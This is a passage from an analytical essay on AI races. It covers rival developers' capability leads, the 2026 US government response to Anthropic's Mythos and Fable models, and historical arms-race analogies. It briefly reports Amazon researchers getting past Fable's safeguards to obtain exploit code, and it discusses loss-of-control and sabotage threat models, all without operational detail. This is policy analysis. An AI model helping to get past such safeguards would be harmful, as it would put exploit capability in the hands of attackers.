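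If the change log is right, OpenAI held its proof for 17 days and released it within four hours of Anthropic's. Anthropic's announcement most likely affected when OpenAI published the proof, but not when it found it. Mathematicians usually give most of the credit to whoever publishes first, so a developer with a finished result has little reason to wait once a rival has one too.

### How large the leads are

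A capability lead is the time a rival would need to match the leader's current ability. Nobody can observe that directly, so researchers usually estimate it from how long ago the leader had the follower's current ability.

Epoch AI measures the gap between developers with an index that combines many benchmarks. In January 2026 it estimated that the best Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. In May the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation put DeepSeek's V4 Pro about eight months behind. Anthropic reported that the length of tasks AI models can handle doubles every four months. At that rate, the leader's models can handle tasks about four times as long as the models of a developer eight months behind can.

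Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that open-weight models trailed the best models of any kind by about three months on average. This can be consistent with a seven-month lag for Chinese models because, although most of the leading open-weight models are now Chinese, Meta's American models were among the best for much of the earlier period.

The leading American companies are much closer to each other. GPT-4 came out in March 2023, and Anthropic took almost a year to release a model that clearly matched it, Claude 3 Opus. In 2026 OpenAI matched Mythos at hacking in 16 days. Release dates are a rough guide because a developer may have a better model that it hasn't released. They are also a poor guide to particular skills, since a company that has caught up on hacking could still be months behind at automating research.

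In the race model, competitors that are close together and know it have the most reason to cut corners. Whether AI developers are in that position depends on how much a short lead is worth. OpenAI stayed in business after Gemini 3 was released, so a lead of a few weeks seems to matter only moderately in ordinary product markets. It would matter far more if the leader could use its model to build a better successor before anyone caught up.

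### Did the announcements cause acceleration?

The delays between announcements and responses look impressive, but most of the work had started earlier.

| Announcement | Response | Delay | What came before |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Google announces Bard | 68 days | Google had described LaMDA in 2021 |
| DeepSeek R1 | OpenAI releases o3-mini | 11 days | OpenAI had announced it a month before R1 |
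| Gemini 3 | OpenAI releases GPT-5.2 | 23 days | OpenAI says work had gone on for months |
| Mythos | OpenAI announces GPT-5.4-Cyber | 7 days | OpenAI had started its access program in February |
| Rumours about Millennium problems | OpenAI gets its Navier–Stokes result | 88 hours after starting | OpenAI had a suitable model but says it had not begun |
| Anthropic's VP ≠ VNP proof | OpenAI publishes its own | 3 hours 47 minutes | OpenAI says it had the proof 17 days earlier |

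Some releases that look like quick responses would happen by coincidence. Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI released 16 major models in 2025, by Andrews and Farboodi's count. If each company released four at random times, the chance that at least one of the other three would release a model within 23 days of a given announcement was about 53%. The chance that a particular rival would do so was about 22%. A quick release is therefore weak evidence of a reaction unless the company also changed its plans.

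Several companies changed their plans. Google loosened its reviews, Altman postponed products, and OpenAI began giving reasoning models away. These decisions affected what companies released, when, and to whom, and they are documented well enough to show that plans already under way can't be the whole explanation. There is much less evidence that an announcement made a rival's underlying models improve faster. The Navier–Stokes case is the best example of an announcement, or at least a rumour, leading a rival to do work it might otherwise not have done, but the evidence depends on OpenAI's own account of when and why it started.

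Acceleration could also take longer to appear and be harder to detect. ChatGPT probably did more than any other release to persuade companies to spend heavily on AI, and that spending paid for the models that came out years later. Comparing release dates would not reveal this effect, because ChatGPT affected every developer at once, leaving no unaffected developer to compare them with.

There is also no clear case here of a leading developer giving up because it learned it was behind. But people mostly write about companies that are still competing. A small company that dropped its plans for a frontier model after seeing GPT-4 would probably not have announced it, so the discouragement effect may be more common than these cases suggest.

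## How the developer's own government responds

A developer's home government has legal authority over the developer, so it can decide who gets to use a new model. In 2026 the US government tried several ways of controlling access, mostly to Anthropic's models, and often improvised the procedure.

### The measures a government can take

A home government has at least seven options, listed here roughly from the gentlest to the most forceful.

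| Measure | US legal authority | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Private briefing | None needed, because the developer volunteers | Anthropic describes Mythos to officials before announcing it |
| Convening an affected industry | None needed for an invitation | The Treasury and the Federal Reserve meet bank chiefs, April 2026 |
| Testing before release | None needed if the developer agrees; Executive Order 14409 provides for a voluntary procedure | US officials test Fable 5's safeguards, 2026 |
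| Limits on who may use the model | No general law, so the developer has to agree | OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 to selected partners first, June 2026 |
| Export controls | Export Control Reform Act of 2018 | The Commerce Department's order to Anthropic, June 2026 |
| Emergency powers | International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977; Defense Production Act of 1950 | The Biden administration makes developers report on large training runs, 2023 |
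| Public ownership | Probably a new act of Congress | None for a frontier developer |

A government can skip steps. Ten days after President Trump signed an order for voluntary testing, his Commerce Department imposed export controls.

Emergency powers are broad but awkward to use on an AI model. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 lets a president who has declared an emergency block dealings with foreigners. But Congress has barred its use against "informational materials", which arguably include an AI model's answers, according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* The Defense Production Act lets the president put government orders ahead of a company's other work.

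No existing US law plainly lets a president take over an AI company. When Harry Truman seized the steel mills in 1952 to avert a strike during the Korean War, the Supreme Court ruled within two months that he had needed authority from Congress. The government can more easily buy shares, as it did in August 2025 when it took a stake of about 10% in the chipmaker Intel, paying with grants it had already awarded.

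### What Anthropic claimed

Anthropic briefed senior officials on Mythos before it announced the model on 7 April 2026, according to RTÉ's *Bessent, Powell warned bank CEOs about Anthropic model risks*. The company publicly claimed that the model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. It said the model had found thousands of serious flaws in a few weeks, mostly without human help.

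Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) gives three examples of software flaws, all of which the maintainers had already fixed. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Another was in FFmpeg, a widely used video program, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without catching the problem. In the third, Mythos combined several flaws in Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, to turn an ordinary user's access into complete control of the machine.

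Anthropic couldn't safely describe the unfixed flaws. For many of them, it published cryptographic hashes, short codes that reveal nothing by themselves but would let the company prove later that it had known the details in April. Others would therefore eventually have discovered a false claim.

In a restricted release called Project Glasswing, Anthropic offered Mythos to 11 launch partners and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. The company set aside up to $100 million in free usage and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. At the time of the announcement, maintainers had repaired fewer than 1% of the flaws Mythos had found, according to Sullivan & Cromwell's *Treasury Secretary and Federal Reserve Chair Warn Bank CEOs About Cybersecurity Risks* (2026).

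Britain's AI Security Institute soon published its own tests in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. Mythos solved 73% of the institute's expert-level hacking puzzles, none of which any model could solve before April 2025. The institute also built a simulated corporate network and set the model a 32-step attack that would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos finished the attack in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps, against 16 for the next best model. But nobody was defending the network, and there was no penalty for setting off alarms, so the institute declined to say whether Mythos could break into a well-defended system.

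### The meeting with the banks

On the day of the announcement, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve chair Jerome Powell met the heads of Bank of America, Citigroup, Goldman Sachs, Morgan Stanley and Wells Fargo in Washington, though many of the bank heads were already in town for an industry meeting. Jamie Dimon of JPMorgan couldn't attend, but his bank was a Glasswing partner.

The Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk in February, and the company was already challenging the label in court. Some of Bloomberg's sources took Powell's presence as a sign that the meeting was about the financial system and unrelated to that dispute.

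Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, said on Fox News that Anthropic had agreed to hold Mythos back "until our officials have figured everything out". Anthropic presented the restricted release as its own decision. Both accounts may be partly right, but neither involves a formal government order.

The meeting produced no rules, written record or public statement. Yale Journal on Regulation's *A Procedural Framework for Frontier-AI Cyber Risk Convenings* treats this as a problem for the banks. If hackers later break into one of them, shareholders could sue its directors for ignoring a warning from the country's two most senior financial officials. Regulators could ask why the bank had not told investors about the risk or improved its security. In either case, nobody would have a document showing what Bessent and Powell had said.

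The article's proposed remedy is a confidential written summary that each bank's board would have to consider. Agencies may prefer to leave no record, because courts can demand documents and because written advice limits what officials can do later. But the banks' lawyers will write their own accounts of the warning, which the agencies won't see and so can't correct.

### Canada and Britain

Canadian and British officials had no authority over Anthropic, so they worked on their own banks.

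The Bank of Canada met on 10 April with the six largest domestic banks, the owner of the Toronto Stock Exchange, the finance department and several regulators. Canada's banking regulator, OSFI, said at the time that it planned no short-term changes to its guidelines (The Star's *Bank of Canada, major lenders met on Anthropic AI cyber risk* (2026)). It kept to that plan in a bulletin later in April, OSFI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The bulletin named Mythos and suggested faster software repairs, better inventories of equipment and more use of AI in defense as ways to meet existing guidelines.

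British officials sounded more alarmed over time. On 22 April, an industry group convened by the Bank of England said the financial sector was "prepared", according to Bloomberg's *UK Banks ‘Prepared’ for Mythos Risk, Industry Group Says* (2026). On 15 May, the Bank, the Treasury and the Financial Conduct Authority warned that current models could outperform a skilled hacker, faster and at lower cost. They told firms how to respond but imposed no new requirements, according to Baker McKenzie's *FCA reinforces supervisory expectations for frontier AI* (2026).

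By July, Andrew Bailey, the Bank's governor, was considering larger changes. In his *Letter from the Governor to Dame Meg Hillier* (2026), written to the chair of Parliament's Treasury Committee, he asked whether banks should be able to rebuild important systems from scratch, or keep a backup facility that could provide a minimum service. He also expected future stress tests to give more weight to attacks that hit several firms at once.

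Bailey pointed out that Mythos could cause trouble even if no criminal used it. When AI finds far more flaws, banks and their suppliers have to install far more fixes, and rushed fixes can cause outages.

### An executive order

Trump had planned to sign an order on advanced AI on 21 May but called it off because he didn't want to get in the way of America's lead in AI, according to *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing* (binarybreakaway, 2026). He signed a revised version on 2 June, eight weeks after the Mythos announcement. The May draft would have given the government up to 90 days with a new model before other trusted partners received it. Some in the industry wanted 14 days, and the final order allows up to 30 (BGR, *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order*, 2026).

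The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), has the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decide which models are good enough at hacking to count as "covered frontier models". The NSA, which handles electronic spying and protects military networks, uses a classified test for this. Developers of those models may then give the government early access and help it choose which organisations get the model next.

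Breaking Defense (2026) pointed out that a developer can refuse to hand over its model, but it can't opt out of the NSA's decision and may not see the reasons for it. Trump also told the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse to coordinate finding software flaws and distributing fixes. The order expressly rules out using its testing provisions to create a mandatory license for new models.

Even so, it was a marked change for an administration that had spent its first year removing rules on AI. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) calls it the administration's first direct involvement in testing frontier models before release.

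### The Commerce Department's order

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. Both had the same underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards and went to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small number of Glasswing partners.

At 5:21 on Friday afternoon, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring a license before any foreign national could use either model anywhere in the world, including the company's own foreign employees in the United States. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

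*U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos'* (Kim, 2026) reports that Lutnick said he was concerned that military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia might exploit the models. The letter gave no details of the threat. The immediate cause seems to have been a report by researchers at Amazon, a Glasswing partner. They had bypassed Fable's safeguards and got the model to identify several software flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them.

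Anthropic obeyed the order and objected to it the same evening. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), it described the technique as little more than asking Fable to read some code and fix its flaws. It argued that applying the same standard to every developer would stop nearly all new releases, because no developer can make a model's safeguards perfect. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but under a law with clear and open procedures.

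Anthropic later gave the tasks in Amazon's report to eight other models. All of them could write the same exploit code, including Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's small, cheap models. The company had an interest in that result. The commerce secretary had been worried about the safeguards, but Anthropic also reported that researchers at the Commerce Department's own Center for AI Standards and Innovation had found both the old and the new ones extremely strong.

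There is a reasonable case for what Lutnick did. Fable was a dangerous model behind a filter, and an official who hears that someone has got past the filter can't know that day how far the method extends. Losing a product for a few weeks does users only temporary harm, which is better than risking an attack on a power grid that nobody could undo. This argument supports the order for the few days experts need to examine the method. It is weaker for the remaining two weeks, and it doesn't explain why the order covered Canadians as well as Russians.

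On 26 June Lutnick exempted Anthropic's foreign staff and a group of trusted partners from the controls on Mythos 5. He lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and the public could use Fable again the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time, though it also blocked harmless programming requests more often.

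According to *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic also committed to giving officials earlier access to models and their safeguards, telling them quickly about serious ways around those safeguards, providing staff and computing power for joint research, and helping to write a voluntary industry standard. Some of this continued existing work, but the government had gained firmer promises of cooperation from a company whose main product it had just taken off the market.

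The February dispute made some observers suspect that the administration was targeting Anthropic. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive* noted that nobody had explained why the order applied to Anthropic alone. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which had roughly matched Mythos Preview at hacking, was still on public sale. But on 26 June OpenAI released its next model, GPT-5.6, only to vetted partners at first, because the government had asked it to (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). By the end of the month the government was therefore restricting both companies, although it had only made a request of OpenAI rather than issuing an order.

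### Is using a model an export?

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it needs a license for something. The Commerce Department often uses such letters to stop chip sales to particular Chinese customers, but it had never used one to control access to an AI model.

American law treats showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country. But someone who uses Fable sees only its answers, not the model's code or numerical weights. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that the Commerce Department had said in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software over the internet was not an export. It also notes that Congress was considering a bill to let the department regulate remote access, which suggests that the department did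 not already have that power.

The department's best answer is probably distillation. If a Chinese company can copy much of Fable's ability by asking it enough questions, giving the company access slowly gives it the technology. The essay in the *Harvard Law Review* questions this argument because the rules don't treat showing a foreigner the version of a program that runs on a computer as an export, even though an engineer can sometimes work out the source code from that version.

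Another difficulty is that Lutnick's order covered every foreigner, but one of the regulations he cited covers only military intelligence services in a short list of countries. Legion LegalTech, a Fable customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, arguing among other things that Lutnick had exceeded his authority. He lifted the controls a week later, which may have left the court with little to decide. If no court rules on whether he had the authority, a future secretary could send the same letter.

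### A voluntary system

On 4 August the White House showed OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and several other companies the testing framework that Trump had ordered in June, but it had no plans to publish the framework (Forlini, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, 2026). Smaller developers didn't know which models it covered, what the thresholds were or who would get early access (Fortune, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, 2026).

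There are good reasons to keep some of this secret. Attackers could learn from a published hacking test what the NSA worries about, and developers could train their models to do well or badly on it. It is harder to see why the names of the trusted partners or the steps in the process need the same protection.

In October, while the framework was still unpublished, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) called it a "de facto" licensing system. It is not formally one, since participation is voluntary and the June order forbids a mandatory license. But a developer deciding whether to refuse will remember what happened to Fable, and that can affect its decision even if the government makes no threat.

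### Will states take control?

People who expect governments to take control of advanced AI point to how governments have treated other technologies that could change the balance of power. The US government developed nuclear weapons itself, restricted the spread of missile technology, and tried with much less success to restrict strong encryption. AI that could design new weapons or improve itself might matter more than any of these, so security officials have strong reasons to want control of it, and they tend to notice such technologies before politicians do.

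A government can control a company without owning it. Officials can ask for regular briefings, place staff in the company's offices and mention export law if it hesitates. A company that depends on government contracts, foreign researchers and scarce electricity will find it hard to refuse. Companies can also strengthen the relationship themselves. Goldstein mentions reports that Anthropic had placed half a dozen engineers at the NSA to work on offensive hacking, in the same month that the Commerce Department shut off the company's models.

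Skeptics reply that governments have already let several expected triggers for intervention pass. Institutions seem to keep their habits much longer than outsiders expect. OpenAI remained a private company after GPT-4 passed a simulated bar exam in March 2023, though twenty years ago it would have seemed reasonable to predict that the state would step in well before a machine could pass graduate-level exams. Similarly, the US government waited until May 2025 to halt funding for the riskiest virus experiments, even though COVID-19 had killed millions of people and many experts thought it might have come from a laboratory.

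The government also has a practical reason for restraint. Many researchers at American AI companies are foreign nationals who would struggle to get security clearances. If the government classified a frontier developer's work, it would lose many of the people who make the work valuable, and some would take their knowledge abroad. The June order caused a similar problem by cutting Anthropic's foreign employees off from models their own company had built.

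It is hard to find peacetime cases in which the American government took tight control of a technology that private companies were already selling to the public. During World War I, the government took over the railroads in December 1917 and the telephone network in 1918, and it had returned both by the spring of 1920.

The two sides are partly arguing about different things. Events in 2026 have counted against the skeptics on access, as a cabinet secretary withdrew a product worldwide three days after its launch, using a power that many lawyers doubt he had. But the skeptics have been right so far about ownership and direction. Trump weakened his own testing order, Lutnick lifted the controls within three weeks, and Anthropic still decides what to build. Short, improvised restrictions now look fairly likely whenever officials see a security threat in a new model, but a government takeover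 probably still requires a war or a much worse accident.

### What provoked a strong response

Governments responded most strongly when they feared a specific harm that an existing agency was supposed to prevent. Banks could see how hackers might use Mythos against them, and the Federal Reserve, OSFI and the Bank of England were already responsible for keeping banks running. In June the fear was that foreign spies would use Fable to hack, and the Commerce Department already had an office for keeping technology away from them. No particular industry was threatened in that case, so an identifiable victim may help prompt a strong response without being essential.

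These features matter only if they were missing from milestones that governments ignored. The table compares five announcements.

| Announcement | Specific harm | Named victim | Agency already responsible | US response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, 7 April | Hacking | Banks | Treasury, Federal Reserve | Urgent meeting the same day |
| GPT-5.5, 23 April | Hacking | Banks | Treasury, Federal Reserve | No public emergency action |
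| Anthropic's report on recursive self-improvement, 4 June | Loss of control over AI, in general terms | Nobody in particular | None | No public action |
| Fable 5, 9 June | Hacking by foreign intelligence services | Nobody in particular | Commerce Department | Export controls in three days |
| OpenAI's automated research intern, 6 September | None | Nobody | None | No public action |

Anthropic's report and the order on Fable are worth comparing because they involve the same company and came eight days apart. Goldstein thought the report was arguably more important. Anthropic had warned that people might lose control of AI systems that build their successors, yet the government's visible reaction that month was to a technique for finding ordinary software flaws.

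The report described a future danger, and officials may reasonably deal with present ones first. OpenAI's research intern is a better test of how officials respond, because the company said it had already built the system. The claimed system was also a step towards the danger Anthropic had described. Yet the claim prompted no public order, rule or emergency meeting, although officials may have discussed it in private.

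GPT-5.5 shows that a specific harm and a responsible agency are not enough to prompt a government response. It could do much the same damage as Mythos, but banks and regulators were already working on the problem when it came out, and OpenAI had not called it too dangerous to sell. Officials may respond to the first model with an alarming capability and treat the next one as part of the same problem.

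There are too few cases to tell which feature matters most. Another plausible explanation is that officials act when they can see an obvious response. Banks can repair software and a company can switch off a model, but nobody has an equally simple remedy for AI that speeds up AI research.

Having an agency already responsible for a subject can make a quick response more likely, even if the response is that nothing needs to change. When Anthropic published new results on lattice cryptography in November, NIST, which sets American encryption standards, said three days later that it remained confident in its standards. No agency has a comparable duty to judge claims about automated AI research. Trump's June order gave the NSA the job of deciding when a model is dangerously good at hacking, and he could have an agency decide when a model is dangerously good at building other models.

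## How rival states respond

The US government could restrict Anthropic's models because the company had to obey American law. A foreign government that felt threatened by them had no such power, but it could try to build something similar, look for a cheaper way to cancel the advantage, or attack the project. States have mostly tried to catch up. The best-documented case is the Soviet crash program to build an atomic bomb, which began two weeks after Hiroshima.

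### The Soviet atomic bomb

Soviet spies began reporting on British bomb research in 1941. The next year a young physicist, Georgy Flyorov, noticed that American scientists had stopped publishing papers on nuclear fission. He wrote to Stalin that this probably meant they were building a weapon. Stalin approved a small program, which had a few dozen scientists in its early years.

The United States bombed Hiroshima on 6 August 1945. On 20 August Stalin signed a decree that put Lavrentiy Beria, his secret-police chief, in charge of the Soviet atomic bomb program, with authority to take almost any labor and materials it needed. Stalin had known about the American project for years, but seeing the bomb work seems to have persuaded him to fund a Soviet one.

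The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949, nearly four years before the date the CIA had thought most likely. The design was a close copy of the Nagasaki bomb, thanks largely to Klaus Fuchs, a physicist on the American project who spied for the Soviets. The historian David Holloway estimated that spying saved the Soviet Union a year or two. The project's remaining speed came from mines, reactors and prison labor, which Stalin could have ordered earlier.

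An opinion essay, *‘Winning’ AI Arms Races*, predicts that the first AGI would have a similar effect. Other countries would learn that AGI was possible and start racing seriously, so the winner might lead by only a year or two. The essay suggests that most advocates of racing have no plan for that time that they would be willing to carry out.

### The hydrogen bomb

Truman announced the Soviet test on 23 September 1949, after an American aircraft had picked up radioactive dust from it. The United States still had far more atomic bombs, but its officials argued about whether to build a hydrogen bomb, which might be a thousand times as powerful.

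In October 1949, when nobody knew how to build a hydrogen bomb, a committee of scientists chaired by Robert Oppenheimer unanimously advised against a crash program to develop one. Most of its members hoped that American restraint would set an example. On 31 January 1950 Truman met three advisers for about seven minutes, asked whether the Russians could build the weapon, was told they could, and decided to go ahead. American physicists found a workable design in 1951 and tested it in November 1952. The Soviet Union tested a bomb of the same general type three years later.

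Andrei Sakharov, who began working on the Soviet hydrogen bomb in 1948 and helped design it, wrote in his memoirs that Stalin's government would have seen an American halt as a trick or a sign of weakness and carried on. He was guessing about leaders he rarely met, but the Soviet project was certainly under way before Truman decided whether to pursue the hydrogen bomb.

### Sputnik and the missile gap

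The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on 4 October 1957. Anyone with a suitable radio could hear it pass overhead, so hardly anybody disputed the achievement. The American response was quick by the standards of governments:

| Date | US response |
|---|---|
| February 1958 | The Defense Department creates ARPA, an agency for advanced research |
| July 1958 | Eisenhower signs the law creating NASA |
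| September 1958 | Eisenhower signs the National Defense Education Act, worth about $1 billion over four years |
| Fiscal year 1959 | Congress gives the National Science Foundation $134 million, up from $40 million the year before |

Officials and members of Congress had been working on education bills before Sputnik's launch, which gave them an argument that their opponents found hard to resist.

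The rocket that launched Sputnik could carry a warhead to the United States, which was alarming, but the launch didn't show how many such missiles the Soviet Union could field. Many Americans still came to believe that it had, or would soon have, far more than the United States. Khrushchev encouraged this belief by boasting that his country was turning out missiles like sausages. Eisenhower had photographs from spy flights that gave him reason to doubt it, but he couldn't publish them without admitting to the flights. John F. Kennedy campaigned on the "missile gap" in 1960.

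The false belief that the Soviet Union was ahead in missiles helped start an American buildup that continued after officials stopped believing it. By late 1961 American intelligence had established that the United States was far ahead, but the Kennedy administration kept buying missiles. By 1967 the United States had 1,054 long-range missiles on land.

For AI, the comparison suggests that an outside test may settle whether a model can do something, but people can still exaggerate the consequences. A rival state mostly wants to know how many copies of the system its competitor can run and what it will use them for, and it can't learn either from a benchmark score.

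### AlphaGo and China's AI plan

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program built by Google's DeepMind, beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol by four games to one at Go, a board game that originated in China. In May 2017 it beat Ke Jie, the top-ranked player in the world, by three games to none in Wuzhen, China. That July, China's State Council published a plan for the country to become the world's main center of AI innovation by 2030, with a core AI industry worth 1 trillion yuan a year (about $150 billion at the time). The investor Kai-Fu Lee later called AlphaGo China's "Sputnik moment".

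The timing only partly supports the view that AlphaGo's matches prompted China's 2017 AI plan. Robin Li, the head of the search company Baidu, had proposed a state-backed "China Brain" project in March 2015, and the government made AI one of the priorities of its "Internet Plus" policy that July, eight months before the match in Seoul. The Obama administration published an AI research strategy in October 2016, which gave Chinese planners a point of comparison. The Wuzhen match took place less than two months before the plan was released, when officials must have already written most of it.

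AlphaGo's victory probably helped people in China who already wanted a national AI plan to get one, and may have made the plan more ambitious. China would very likely have had such a plan by 2020 even if Lee Sedol had won. Stalin's decree on the atomic bomb is a much clearer case of a milestone changing a rival's effort, because the Soviet program had been running at a low level for more than two years and changed within two weeks of Hiroshima.

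### A cheaper counter

On 23 March 1983 Ronald Reagan asked American scientists to find a way of making nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete". The research program that followed, the Strategic Defense Initiative, was meant to produce a shield against Soviet missiles, possibly using lasers in space. No such shield existed when Reagan spoke, and Soviet leaders had to decide how to respond before anyone knew whether one could be built.

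Yuri Andropov, the Soviet leader, said within days that the United States wanted to be able to strike first without fear of retaliation. Parts of the Soviet arms industry wanted to copy the American program, and in 1985 the government approved a long list of projects, including weapons in space. But a group of Soviet scientists led by the physicist Yevgeny Velikhov argued that it would be much cheaper to defeat a shield than to build one, for example by adding decoys or using rockets that burned out before a laser could hit them. Pavel Podvig, a researcher who studied Soviet documents from the period, found that many of the approved projects were older ones with a new justification, and that those who favored cheap countermeasures largely prevailed.

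The American official Paul Nitze effectively accepted the Soviet scientists' logic in 1985, when he said that a missile shield would be worth deploying only if adding to it cost less than overcoming the addition. For example, if stopping one more warhead costs $10 million and adding one more convincing decoy costs $1 million, the attacker can stay ahead indefinitely on a tenth of the defender's budget.

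The United States had spent about $30 billion on a missile shield by 1993 without deploying one, but the program still helped block an arms agreement. At a summit in Reykjavik in October 1986, Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev came close to agreeing on very deep cuts in nuclear weapons, but Gorbachev insisted that the Americans confine the program to the laboratory and Reagan refused. The following year Gorbachev dropped that condition for medium-range missiles, and the two countries signed a treaty banning them.

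The political scientist James Fearon thinks that a country with nuclear weapons but no AGI would remain very dangerous to invade. He gives his reasons in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025). If AGI could break into the computers that control nuclear weapons, a rival could disconnect them from outside networks. If it could predict an enemy general's plans, the general could choose among them by flipping a coin. Even a perfect missile shield wouldn't stop someone from smuggling a bomb into a city, as traffickers smuggle drugs.

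Fearon admits that he has no answer to an AGI that could brainwash a country's leaders. He also expects AGI to help terrorists make biological weapons, which nuclear deterrence does little to prevent. Despite these limits, his argument bears directly on whether losing the race would be a disaster for a nuclear power. Consistent with that argument, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) recommend in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* that the United States make its AI industry harder to disrupt and prepare defenses against a rival's AI-enabled weapons, regardless of who reaches AGI first.

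### When would an attack pay?

War is expensive, so two states should usually be able to find a deal that both prefer to fighting. Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) gives two main reasons they may fail. Each side knows things about its own strength that it has an incentive to misrepresent. A state may also be unable to credibly promise to keep a deal, which political scientists call a commitment problem.

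Suppose two states are dividing something worth 100, and each would lose 10 by fighting a war, whether or not it won. Today each has a 50% chance of winning, so each can expect 50 − 10 = 40 from fighting. One of them is about to develop a technology that will raise its chance to 90%. It could then expect 90 − 10 = 80 from a war, so it would have no reason to leave the other state more than 20. Both would do better than by fighting today if the rising state kept 55 and gave the other 45 permanently, but nothing would make it keep a promise to do so once it had the technology.

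*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* argues that AI may create both information and commitment problems between rival states. Developers can exaggerate or conceal what their systems do, and a government that expects its developers to automate AI research can't easily bind its successors to share the benefits.

None of this means that an attack is worthwhile. As a rough condition, it pays only if

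chance the claim is true × chance the strike works × loss avoided > cost of attacking

Suppose a government thinks a rival's claim has a 30% chance of being true and a strike has a 50% chance of working. It would lose 100 if the rival succeeded and 20 by attacking. The expected benefit of a strike is 0.3 × 0.5 × 100 = 15, which is less than 20, so the government should hold back. These numbers are invented, but changing them one at a time shows how each affects the decision.

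| Situation | Expected benefit | Cost | Does an attack pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 15 | 20 | No |
| Outside tests raise belief in the claim to 80% | 40 | 20 | Yes |
| The same, but the rival's lead would soon fade, so the loss is only 30 | 12 | 20 | No |
| The same as the second row, but the rival has dispersed its computers, so a strike works 20% of the time | 16 | 20 | No |
| The same as the second row, but the rival might retaliate with nuclear weapons | 40 | 200 | No |

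Independent testing protects investors and the public from false claims, but it could in principle make a true claim more dangerous to the country that makes it, because evidence that convinces a developer's customers also convinces foreign intelligence services.

The condition leaves out the option of waiting. A government that waits may learn that the claim was false, but the rival may use the time to hide or protect its computers. If the chance of a successful strike is falling quickly, a nervous government might attack on evidence it would otherwise consider too weak.

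Karl Mueller of RAND, in another chapter of the volume by Kreps and colleagues, stresses that leaders act on what they believe about AGI, whether or not it is true. Even if Fearon is right that AGI won't cancel nuclear deterrence, a president could still attack for fear that it would.

### Two attacks that didn't happen

The United States had a monopoly on atomic bombs until August 1949, and some prominent people wanted to use that advantage. General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, wrote in 1946 that a truly ruthless United States would not let any unfriendly country build nuclear weapons. The mathematician John von Neumann favored striking the Soviet Union before it was ready.

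The American government never came close to launching a strike to stop the Soviet Union from getting the bomb. In mid-1947 it had about 13 atomic bombs, none of them assembled, and it didn't know where most of the Soviet nuclear facilities were. The Soviet army could probably have overrun much of western Europe in response. Many officials also thought starting such a war would be wrong. The CIA considered 1953 the most likely date for a Soviet bomb, so the matter didn't seem urgent. The United States stood to lose a lot from a Soviet bomb, but a strike was unlikely to work and would have had severe consequences.

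The United States came closer to attacking China's nuclear program. In July 1963 Kennedy asked Averell Harriman, his envoy in Moscow, to find out whether Khrushchev would help stop the program, or at least tolerate American action against it. Khrushchev wasn't interested. American military planners drew up options for attacking the Chinese sites, but a State Department study concluded that a small Chinese arsenal would not greatly change the balance of power and that China could rebuild after a strike.

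On 15 September 1964 Lyndon Johnson's senior advisers decided they would rather let China test a nuclear bomb than attack the country without provocation. China tested one on 16 October. American analysts had expected the bomb to use plutonium, but the debris showed that it used uranium, so even a well-executed strike on the plutonium program might have missed the facilities that supplied the bomb's uranium.

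States have been more willing to attack countries that couldn't retaliate with nuclear weapons. Israel bombed a reactor in Iraq in 1981 and another in Syria in 2007, and Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. The United States and China are the countries most likely to claim AGI first, and both have nuclear weapons, so the cases of restraint are probably the better guide. But there are only two, and in both, American officials expected to remain safe after the rival succeeded. A government that expected a rival's AI to leave it defenseless might be less restrained.

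### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) contains the best-known proposal for keeping AI rivalry between states stable. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They call their proposal Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which neither side dares to strike because the other could still destroy it.

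*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues that a state with sole control of superintelligence could develop new weapons faster than anyone could respond. Other states couldn't rely on its promises, and they would suffer too if it lost control of the system. They would therefore sabotage the project before it succeeded, perhaps by corrupting a training run through a cyberattack and, if that failed, by bombing data centers. A state that expected this would not try to dominate its rivals through AI.

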